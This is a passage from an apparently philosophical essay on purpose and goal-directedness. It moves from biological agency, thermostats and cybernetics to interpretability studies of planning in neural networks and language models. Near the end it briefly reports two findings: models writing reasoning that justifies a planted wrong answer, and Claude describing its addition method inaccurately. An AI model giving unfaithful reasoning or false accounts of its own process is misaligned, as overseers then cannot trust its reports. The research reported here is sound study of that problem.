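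They accept that some physical mechanism underlies every case, but argue that describing the mechanism is often the wrong tool, just as nobody would debug a computer program by calculating the movements of electrons. They cite one experiment in which a simple stimulus made cells build an eye, and another in which a 24-hour treatment triggered a year and a half of leg regrowth. An experimenter could not have directed each cell separately, but did not need to, because the cells did the rest. They also claim that researchers found these abilities by treating tissues as problem-solvers, and that knowing the molecules had not been enough.

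This is a good argument for studying tissues at a level above single molecules, but a weaker one for describing them in mental terms. A driver can start a car with very little effort by turning a key, but this shows only that someone has already organised the engine. A useful way of thinking can also be false. Roux's theory that cell division shares out a plan of the body led to some of the most important experiments in embryology, including the ones that refuted it. Levin and Resnik would reply that they are offering a practical test rather than a claim about hidden minds. But they also say that recognising an agent depends on the observer, and it is hard to see how the reason an embryo grows a leg could depend on which methods a scientist uses.

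DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the approach lacks a research programme. In their view, goal-directedness either is adaptation, which natural selection explains, or involves mental representations of goals, which occur only in some animals with complex nervous systems. They think this leaves nothing for "agency" to explain. We can investigate why a wound heals by changing the signals between cells, but we can't remove the wound's agency and compare the result. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

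They also object that we can't tell which goal a simple system has. If a stem cell dies without becoming a specialised cell, for example, we can't tell whether dying was its goal. Bodies tend to die whatever happens to them, but nobody thinks death is their purpose. Experiments like the one on tadpoles provide a partial answer, because we can displace a structure and see where it returns. The same test suggests that death isn't a body's goal, since an ageing body that recovers from an illness doesn't then bring about its death in another way. But a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl, so returning isn't enough to show that something has a goal. Natural selection is the most promising way to distinguish the tadpole's jaw from the marble.

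Selection may explain these repairs even though few sea-urchin embryos in the wild lose exactly half their cells, because it doesn't have to prepare an embryo for each injury separately. Eggs vary in size, and a mechanism that keeps the proportions right in slightly smaller eggs may also work in half an egg. The biologist Gustav Wolff had used abilities of this kind to argue for vitalism, the view that life involves something beyond physics and chemistry. Driesch replied that they would at most prove that life has ends, because a machine might still be responsible.

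The criticism by DiFrisco and Gawne applies best to people who think neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. The science writer Philip Ball objects in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that they "tilted at a broad target", and Levin and Resnik do say their claims are compatible with molecular biology. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) try to make the idea measurable by looking at how efficiently a living system searches for solutions to a problem. This is a step towards what the critics ask for. But a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl much faster than it would by moving at random, so efficiency alone would not show that a system is thinking.

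Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. Their test is whether something could maintain itself if we moved it elsewhere in its normal surroundings without carefully reconnecting it. Most organisms and many cells pass, so they are candidates for having goals, but most tissues and organs fail. A tadpole is therefore a candidate but its jaw is not, which seems reasonable. The test gives an odd result for nerve cells, though. Bourrat and Barron say that long motor neurons are too specialised to survive for long on their own, yet one of Russell's best examples is a cut motor nerve, whose fibres grow through scar tissue for weeks until they reach the wasted muscle, connect with it and stop. So a cell can keep working towards a particular result even if it can't live independently.

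None of these writers' accounts requires an embryo to foresee its body. Levin uses the most mental language but sets the weakest requirements, since the lowest forms of intelligence on his account need only persistence and plasticity. He and Resnik accept that, by this standard, a household thermostat is also an agent.

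## Thermostats and target-seeking machines

Others credited machines with goals of their own before Levin and Resnik did. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that a torpedo that steers itself towards its target is intrinsically purposeful, and that negative feedback explains how this is possible. If they were right, premise 4 is false, because what stands in for the torpedo's end is an error in its course, not an idea.

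### Purpose as behaviour under feedback

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician, Julian Bigelow an engineer and Arturo Rosenblueth a physiologist. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their proposal to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds, the gun has to aim a kilometre ahead of the aircraft.

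Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not at what the object is made of. They sorted behaviour with four questions, each asked only if the answer to the previous one was yes.

| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive, like a thrown stone or a soaring bird |
| Can we interpret what it does as directed to a goal? | Purposeful, like a target-seeking torpedo | Random, like a roulette wheel |
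| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Teleological, like an amoeba following a source | Non-teleological, like a snake's strike |
| Does it extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive, like a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive, like the amoeba, or a bloodhound on a trail |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock's movement has no such final condition. Someone can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo differs from both because the target's position affects its steering during the run.

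Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a machine chasing a light is 4 degrees off course, and each correction turns it back by one and a half times the error. It overshoots, but its errors shrink from 4 degrees to −2, 1 and −0.5, so it soon points at the light. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the errors grow from 4 degrees to −6, 9 and −13.5, and it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. The patient is still trying to drink, so behaviour can have a purpose even when faulty feedback makes it fail.

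They are less clear about whether purpose *requires* feedback. A snake strikes too fast to correct its aim, and they list its strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But they also say that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because signals from the goal must direct it at some time. They strictly equate only "teleological" behaviour with negative feedback. This narrower claim is safer, since it allows for purposes without correction, such as the dart-thrower's.

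Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects. A torpedo guided by feedback needs no such cause, because it responds to how far off target it currently is. Its behavior is therefore compatible with premises 2 and 3 and with determinism.

### A heated house and a marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl also returns to the same place after a disturbance, so we need to know what a thermostat does that a marble doesn't.

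Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. A thermostat turns its 10-kilowatt furnace on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. When it is 10 degrees outside, the house loses about 2 kilowatts, so the furnace runs for a fifth of the time. Overnight the temperature outside falls to zero. The house then loses about 4 kilowatts, the furnace runs for two fifths of the time, and the room stays close to 20 degrees. If the furnace had supplied a steady 2 kilowatts, the room would have cooled to 10 degrees.

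Suppose we paint a dot at the centre of a bowl that is part of a sphere with a radius of 20 centimetres. Wherever we release the marble, it settles on the dot. But if we tilt the bowl by 10 degrees, the lowest point moves about 3.5 centimetres from the dot, and the marble settles at the new lowest point. Like the house with the steady heater, it reaches a new balance that depends on the disturbance. When we level the bowl, the marble rolls back to the dot only because the disturbance has gone.

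The size of the shift can't be the whole difference, because some feedback systems also settle a little way from their set value. How the correction comes about matters more. The slope pushes the marble back directly, so the marble can't be on the slope without being pushed. In the house, a sensor measures the temperature and controls a furnace that has its own fuel. If we cut the wire between them, the room can be just as cold without any correction. We can also mislead the sensor, whereas the marble takes no measurement that could go wrong. If a lamp keeps the sensor at 21 degrees, the furnace stays off while the room gets colder.

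So only the thermostat has negative feedback in the strict sense, which makes it a candidate for having a purpose. Its effect also helps explain why it is there, since people install thermostats to keep rooms warm. A follower of Aquinas would say that the purpose therefore belongs to those people, as the arrow's belongs to the archer. But warm-blooded animals regulate their temperature in a similar way, and natural selection can explain why they do so without appealing to an installer.

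### Perry's stricter requirement

Perry had already considered the thermostat in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) and decided that it fell short of purpose. He begins with simpler cases. A moving body that slows down tends towards rest, but it no more slows down for the sake of stopping than for the sake of any speed it passes through on the way, even though rest seems special to us. Similarly, energy tends to spread out until it can do no more work. This would be the purpose of the universe only if each change of energy happened at least partly *because* it was a step towards that state.

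Restoring a balance is more than a tendency. An ordinary clock tends to run down, but nothing in it rewinds the spring. A self-winding clock has a mechanism that restores the tension whenever it runs out, and Perry thought it resembled an organism in this respect. A candle flame that recovers its shape after a gust was not an example for him, because the flame does nothing to counteract the wind. He accepted the thermostat as an example even though people had designed it, since a similar mechanism could have arisen in nature.

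He summed up such cases in the formula

E + R = C

Here E is what the environment does, R is the system's response, and C is the constant result. In the house, the cold removes 4 kilowatts and the furnace adds 4, so the sum is zero. The result can also be the next step in a series, as when an organism grows towards maturity through changing conditions. Or the response can begin early, as when a bird avoids winter by flying south at the first signs of autumn.

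Perry denied that any of these responses occurs because of its result. Given the rule, the stimulus determines the response, and the constant result follows. For a response to occur because of its result, it would have to occur when it would lead to that result and not occur otherwise.

We can apply this test to a thermostat by changing what its response achieves. Suppose someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of the furnace. When the room cools to 19.5 degrees, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and leaves it running indefinitely, even though this makes the room colder. It responds to the cold whether or not its response warms the room. In the comparable experiment, the rats did adjust, pressing less once the food came whether or not they pressed.

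In an earlier paper, Perry had provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. The thermostat doesn't meet this definition because it has no expectation about what the furnace will do. Perry said it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature "good" for the thermostat and an open window "bad", though he preferred to keep such terms for responses that can be modified. He ends the later paper by saying that we must look further for conduct that occurs because of the adjustment it brings about.

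This is a good argument about each response, but it leaves out why the mechanism exists. Perry mentions that natural selection might preserve mechanisms whose responses help an organism survive. On Wright's account, a shivering animal can therefore be acting for the sake of warmth even if nothing in it expects to get warmer.

### Plasticity, correlation and persistence

In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning expectations or natural selection. Three definitions were especially influential:

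1. R. B. Braithwaite relied on plasticity. Behaviour is directed to an outcome if it reaches that outcome in a range of circumstances and by different causal chains. He called this range its *variancy*.
2. Gerd Sommerhoff relied on what he called *directive correlation*. A response and a disturbance both depend on some earlier condition. If that condition had been different, within certain limits, both would have changed in such a way that together they still produced the same outcome.
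3. Ernest Nagel relied on persistence. A system is directed to an outcome if a change that would otherwise prevent the outcome leads to other changes in the system that make up for it.

The anti-aircraft predictor illustrates Sommerhoff's definition. The aircraft's recent course determines both where it will be when the shell arrives and where the gun points. If the aircraft had taken a different course, the gun would have pointed somewhere else and could still have hit it. A fixed gun might hit the same aircraft by luck, but its aim would not have changed with the aircraft's course. Sommerhoff's definition can therefore cover a snake's strike, which matches the frog's position even though the snake can't correct the strike.

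Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, points out that on such theories, a system's goal depends on how the system works now, not on its history or what its designer intended. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener gave a reason to ignore the designer's intentions when they observed that someone might build a weapon that pursued innocent people, even though he didn't intend it to. On these theories, even a system that came about by accident could have a goal.

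The marble is a problem for such theories because they can't exclude it by its history. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) discusses the philosopher Justin Garson's objection that a marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, since it reaches the bottom from any starting point and adjusts its path to obstacles. Kodaj replies that barriers inside the bowl would stop the marble, whereas a rat in a maze would go round or climb over them. But a marble can roll around a narrow peg, and a rat can't get past every wall, so the reply shows only that the marble is less persistent than the rat.

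Nagel excluded the marble in a better way, by requiring that the quantities that compensate for each other be able to vary independently. The room's temperature and the furnace's output can vary independently, as they do when someone cuts the thermostat's wire, but the marble's position fixes the push from the slope.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had a different worry about plasticity, which was that we can make any process look plastic by describing its starting points more finely than its outcome. For example, a rat that finds food from only one corner of a maze finds it from many places if we count every slight difference in where it stands as a new starting point. Kodaj answers that we should describe the start and the outcome in equal detail. This seems right, but it means we have to choose a suitable level of detail before we can say how plastic the behaviour is.

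### When there is nothing to reach

In 1950, the American philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the feedback definition covered too much, because almost any behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to the state in which it ends. A clock that happens to stop at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite relation in time to another event, but it was not aiming at midnight.

He also thought the definition covered too little, because people look for things that are not there. A man may feel around in a drawer for matches when the drawer contains none, so no signal from the matches can guide his hand.

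The thermostat suggests a partial answer. If it is −40 degrees outside, our furnace can heat the house to only 10 degrees, however long it runs. The room never reaches 20 degrees, so no signal can come from a room at that temperature, but the thermostat still compares the actual temperature with its set value. "Signals from the goal" was therefore a poor description of this kind of feedback. This answer doesn't obviously help with the matches, though, because the man's search depends on something in him that stands for matches, which the feedback definition doesn't cover.

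Taylor, a critic of the machine theory, proposed that purposive behaviour needs a desire for something in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. He allowed that the desire might not be felt and the belief might be tacit, so even he didn't require conscious anticipation in the sense of felt experience.

The definitions based on plasticity and persistence face a similar problem. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mouse-hole from which no mouse comes. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour doesn't reach one by any route. We might reply that if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it.

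Tugby argues that this is harder to get right than it looks. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have brought out some salmon at that moment, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. Then it is false that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared, although it was waiting for one. We could add that the cat's state must stay the same while the mouse is there. But things outside the animal can also interfere. A hawk may keep trying to kill its prey while strange shadows make it miss every time. If we add "unless some obstacle prevents it", we have to say what counts as an obstacle. If anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse counts, the claim becomes trivial.

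Philosophers have met the same difficulty in defining dispositions such as fragility. Tugby's example is a pile of uranium that is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, even if the reaction never happens because boron rods would prevent it. He suggests that goal-directedness is likewise a real disposition, or *power*, of a complex system. On this view, what the cat would do in other circumstances is a symptom of its goal rather than what having the goal consists in.

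This allows for failure, since a power can exist without ever producing its result. But it also risks attributing goals to too many things. Kodaj objects that an electron has a power to repel other electrons but does nothing for the sake of repelling them. Tugby proposes that a goal-directed power must be plastic and persistent, although he accepts that someone who sets a low threshold for these traits may have to count most powers as goal-directed. He also says it is unclear whether the theory can handle goals that are impossible to achieve.

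The cat has the power to catch mice even when it is asleep on a chair, so having the power can't by itself show that the crouching is for the sake of a mouse. Tugby could say that the cat exercises this power when it crouches but not when it sleeps. That is plausible, but then we need to know what makes the crouch an exercise of this power rather than another.

### Too many goals

Scheffler's cat illustrates this second problem. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have pursued that too. So if what the cat would have done determines its goal, it seems to have been crouching for cream as much as for a mouse.

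Kodaj considers another version of the problem, about side effects. A rat always touches food with its snout before eating, and it may always defecate afterwards. Its behaviour is then as plastic and persistent with respect to these results as to eating. Kodaj replies that touching the food can plausibly count as part of the goal, and that an experimenter could prevent the rat from defecating and see whether it still went to the food. This is a sensible way to deal with side effects, but it doesn't help with the cream, because the cream is an alternative to the mouse and not a side effect of getting it.

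If a thermostat's goal is whatever it persistently regulates, the method of separating results also suggests that its goal is a warm sensor rather than a warm room. The sensor and the room are normally both at about 20 degrees, but when a lamp heats the sensor, the thermostat keeps responding to the sensor's temperature, whatever happens to the room. We say that it is supposed to warm the room because people make thermostats for that purpose, and these definitions leave out that kind of history.

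According to Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock hold that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger field that surrounds it. For a torpedo that homes in on noise, the field would be the sound spreading from a ship. If the torpedo strays, it is still within the sound, which can bring it back. This view accounts well for plasticity and persistence. It may even help with Scheffler's cat, because there could be a smell of mice around the hole but no smell of cream.

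However, a field doesn't determine a goal on its own. Two torpedoes could be in the same sound field, one wired to turn towards noise and the other to turn away. Hill and colleagues make a similar objection using the worm *C. elegans*, which finds the bacteria it eats by their smell. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, and certain worms approach them at first but learn to avoid the smell. The worms' response changes even though the bacteria stay the same. McShea and Babcock could still say that the field guides whichever response the worm has, but then the field is only part of the explanation.

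### The capacity to make mistakes

Hill and colleagues start from the fact that goal-directed activities can go wrong. Blood, for example, should clot when there is a wound, neither too early nor too late, and not otherwise. They don't think such standards require a conscious being to apply them.

In their view, mistakes are possible because living things respond to *markers*, which are signs of the things that matter to them. Platelets, the small bodies in blood that start a clot, detect wounds only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that wounds usually expose. The same sequence can occur on a fatty deposit in an artery, and the platelets may then start a clot that blocks the artery. Animals also rely on markers when they eat. Food can take hours to nourish the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until then would eat far too much. The stretching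 of its stomach helps stop it earlier.

This gives a better answer to the problem of the misled sensor. Critics of Nagel had argued that, on his definition, an immune system that persistently attacks the body's own cells, as happens in some diseases, would have the goal of destroying the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, but it attacks body cells because it can't distinguish their markers from those of an infection. Similarly, we could say that the thermostat under the lamp is still for warming the room, but the sensor's temperature is a misleading marker. During the war, ships towed noise-makers to draw torpedoes away, and a torpedo that went for one had missed its target in the same way.

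Hill and colleagues write about living systems, and their standard may not apply to machines. They judge actions by whether they are effective in the organism's environment, beginning with goals such as staying alive and reproducing. A thermostat is no worse off in a cold room, so if it makes mistakes, the standard has to come from something else, such as what people make thermostats for.

Inferring what a process is for from its mistakes can also be circular. A clot in an unwounded artery is a mistake only if clotting is for stopping blood loss, so we can't identify the mistake first and then infer the purpose. A function fixed by natural selection could provide the standard independently, because earlier clots that closed wounds help to explain why blood clots today. Hill and colleagues prefer to understand function as what a part contributes to the system now. They would then have to explain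 why survival sets the standard. That seems reasonable for a whole organism, but less obvious for a goal that doesn't help the organism survive.

### Whether a goal needs an inner representation

Woodfield thought that the theories based on outward behaviour left out the essential part of having a goal, which is an internal state that represents it. People have such a state when they act on a desire and a belief. He held that animals and machines have goals only to the extent that they have internal states resembling desires and beliefs.

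Woodfield's appeal to inner representations explains the cat better than the other theories do. A cat that represents a mouse can be waiting for one even if no mouse exists, and even if it would also accept cream. The representation also explains what makes the present crouch an exercise of one power rather than another. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have literal inner representations. That is a problem for anyone who insists that thermostats have goals, but Woodfield could reply that they have none, or have them only by analogy.

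The thermostat comes fairly close to meeting his requirement. Its set value exists before the room is warm, helps determine what the furnace does, and stays the same even if the room never reaches 20 degrees. In these ways the set value resembles a desire. But nothing in the thermostat resembles the belief that running the furnace will warm the room, so if it were wired to an air conditioner instead, it would keep the air conditioner running in a cold house. Its sensor can misrepresent the present temperature, but the thermostat has no state that represents what its switching will achieve, so it can't be mistaken about that.

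Hill and colleagues describe something like a thermostat's set value in young zebra finches. A male learns his song by copying his father's and practises it thousands of times. Certain brain cells are more active when an attempt is closer to the song he learned from his father. A stored standard therefore seems to guide his practice before he can sing the song well. Unlike a thermostat's setting, this standard comes from the finch's own experience. Hill and colleagues suspect that nest-building birds also work to an internal standard, but say nobody has tested this yet.

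Unlike an ordinary thermostat, some heating controllers use a mathematical model of the building to forecast the effects of different heating schedules, then choose a schedule based on its forecast. Suppose the room is at 14 degrees and should reach 20 by seven in the morning. If the furnace is modeled as warming the room by 2 degrees an hour, the controller starts it at four. If an engineer then updates the model for a weaker furnace that provides only 1.5 degrees an hour, the controller starts it at three the next morning, without ever having warmed the room too late. Similarly, the rats responded to the change in the food's value before pressing had brought them any bad food.

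This controller seems to satisfy Perry's definition. It starts at three because the forecast for that schedule matches the target temperature, and the forecast can be wrong if someone leaves a window open. We have no reason to think the forecast is conscious. Perry might have said that a forecast is not a real expectation unless the machine is aware of it, but he had set out to study purpose as an objective phenomenon, and he doesn't mention awareness in his argument against the thermostat. The ordinary thermostat fails his definition because its response, unlike the controller's, doesn't depend on what the response will achieve.

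A defender of conscious purpose can reply that the engineer foresaw warm mornings and built that expectation into the controller. But her idea, like the absent-minded driver's decision at breakfast, explains only how the guiding state originated, and the controller will make its forecast even if she has forgotten that the device exists. The defender's reply would be weaker still against a system that had learned for itself what its actions would bring about.

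## Neural networks that represent a result before producing it

An engineer gave the heating controller its model of the building. Some neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting their many internal connections, seem to have learned to anticipate results without being given such a model. Researchers can also read and change the activity inside a running network more precisely than they yet can in a rat. They can therefore investigate whether a network has pre-perception in the literal sense, meaning an internal state that represents a later result and steers the network towards it.

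### Reading a future push

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned from reward to play on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The network has no built-in component for predicting what its moves will do. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

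To see whether these numbers carried information about later pushes, the researchers had the trained network play 3,000 games. For each square at each moment, they recorded whether the network later pushed a box off that square and, if so, the direction of the next such push. They then trained a *linear probe* to predict the answer (up, down, left, right or never) from the square's 32 numbers. For each answer, the probe multiplies the numbers by 32 fixed weights and adds up the products, and it picks the answer with the highest total. This formula is too simple to solve a Sokoban puzzle, so if it predicts pushes well, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to predict them.

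Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it predicts a direction with how many of the actual pushes in that direction it finds. A perfect score is 1. When a probe on the second layer predicted an upward push, it was right 91 per cent of the time, and it found 92 per cent of the actual upward pushes, for a score of 0.91. A similar probe given only what was on that square of the board scored 0.

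That comparison is too easy, because one square of the board reveals very little about what will happen there. When both probes also had the eight surrounding squares, they scored about 0.93 and 0.40. Nine squares still leave out most of the board, but the network's memory evidently contains information from further away, stored where it is relevant.

When the researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor that the box would have blocked, and then a longer route replaced them. The routes often contained mistakes, most of which disappeared later. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before starting, the probe's predictions became more accurate during the wait, although nothing on the board had changed.

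### Changing the plan

A barometer predicts rain, but nobody can bring on a storm by turning its needle. The network's activity might likewise predict its pushes without helping to produce them. Bush and colleagues tested this by changing the activity. To make a square carry a chosen answer, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the square's 32 numbers:

new activity = old activity + weights for the chosen answer

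This always raises the probe's total for that answer by the sum of the squared weights, so a change in the probe's reading would prove nothing, and they had to check whether the network played differently.

They used 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short one. The edit marked the short route with "never" and the start of the long one with the appropriate direction. It counted as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they also added random numbers of about the same size.

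| Route edited | Numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's path | Probe weights | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's path | Random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | Probe weights | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route | Random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random numbers worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, perhaps because anything that disrupts the short route leaves only the long one. This may also explain some of the real edits' success, but the real edits worked much more often, so what they represented mattered.

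Another set of levels provides better evidence. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the network pushes the nearer box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. It normally solved none of these 200 levels, but it solved most of them when the researchers made it wait before moving. In one version of the experiment, instead of making it wait, they edited only its representation of the path it would take, so that the path included stepping into the corridor. When they made this edit in the second layer, the network often pushed the box out of the way. Changing how it represented a later step had therefore changed an earlier step, although the researchers had edited nothing about the box.

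The network therefore has an internal representation that exists before the pushes, helps to produce them and can be mistaken. It is less certain that the network evaluates its plans, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires. Their evidence is mainly selected examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. They also didn't run anything like the outcome devaluation test, so we don't know whether the network would abandon a plan if the result lost its value.

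A defender of conscious purpose could again appeal to the people who built the network. They wanted it to solve puzzles, but none of them had in mind the route it would find for a particular box.

### Looking ahead in chess

In an earlier study of chess, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network in the program Leela Chess Zero, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They altered the network's activity at individual squares and found that changes at squares where pieces would move later in the solution had an unusually large effect on its choice of the current move. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and could not determine exactly what algorithm the network used. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that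 the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves, though this varied greatly with the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles that the network gets wrong, and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead. If this is right, a network can represent a good continuation and still play a different move. To show that a network acted for a result, we therefore need evidence that its representation of the result guided the particular act, as well as evidence that the representation exists.

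### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a model writing a couplet could wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They worked at Anthropic, which made the model. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

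A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. So the researchers built a *replacement model*, which imitates Claude using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

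The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthening "green" affected the last word only when done at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the last one. The phrase "like a" suits a line that will end in an animal, and without the "rabbit" features Claude chose wording that led to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

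That line is more informative because it doesn't rhyme. Claude still wrote a sensible line leading up to the ending that the edit gave it. If the "green" feature only made Claude more likely to say "green" next, we would expect the word to appear immediately. The feature seems to represent where the line is going. One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word, or the researchers may have been lenient in counting successes.

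Claude's representation of "rabbit" comes from "carrot" and "grab it", since a word that Claude has not yet written can't cause anything. But the representation also influences which words Claude uses to reach the rhyme, which a mere echo of the earlier words need not do. It also resembles an idea of an end because the word it represents may never be written. "Habit" was active at the line break too and never appeared in the poem, just as the walker's drink never exists if the water is off.

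### What the methods may miss

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may sometimes improvise. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The study therefore shows that Claude can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't establish how often Claude does so.

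The replacement model also doesn't reproduce Claude's activity exactly, and some of its connections may not exist in Claude at all. It takes as given the attention mechanism, which moves information from one word to another, so the tracing will miss any part of a plan that works by changing what Claude attends to. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in what Claude writes, which are real even if the tracing is wrong.

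A large edit can push a network into a state it would never normally reach, and Bush and colleagues found that edits which were too strong worked less well. Adding a representation to a network also shows only that it can direct behaviour, not that it was doing so before the edit. Suppressing activity that was already there is better evidence of what normally directs behaviour, so removing "rabbit" is more informative about ordinary rhyming than adding "green".

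Later studies make it less likely that the result was peculiar to one model or method. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. It also cites experiments in which researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer and the model writes reasoning that justifies that answer. The answer must have been influencing the reasoning before the model stated it. This is weaker evidence of anticipation than the rhymes, because the model got the answer from the researchers' suggestion.

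*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) used a different technique and found planned rhymes in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a line ending in "coming fight", and the researchers could already detect "fight" at the start of that line. When they replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme had also changed to fit the new plan.

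### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, were looking for whatever the model is in a position to say. Their technique, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the model's activity now would affect what it says now or later. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is the activity in that layer at one token, and h(final) is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying the model's current activity by J, and then by the model's own table for turning activity into words, ranks the words that the activity generally disposes the model to produce. Activity might lead to a word in one text by accident, so averaging helps pick out words that the model is disposed to produce in many contexts.

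They call the activity that corresponds to a small number of such words the *J-space*. It never accounts for more than about a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens, and when they replaced it with "rugby", the model named rugby. To check that this effect was specific to the J-space, they split the representations of various concepts into the parts inside and outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the much larger part outside.

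The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered eight without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered six. Across fifty similar questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this,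 but they did appear when the researchers asked for the count. Changing them altered the model's answer but not its line breaks.

So the same information can guide the model's behaviour whether or not it is in a form the model can report. This is close to the kind of case that the priming experiments did not reliably provide in people, but it isn't quite a counterexample to premise 5, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text so far, not an end. The planned rhyme is an end, but the researchers found it in the J-space, where it is at least in a reportable form.

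The model's reports of how it reaches a result are also less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out its last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### Why a reportable plan need not be felt

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that their paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, although Anthropic doesn't claim that its models are conscious. The paper compares the J-space with the *global workspace*. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it becomes available to all of them at once.

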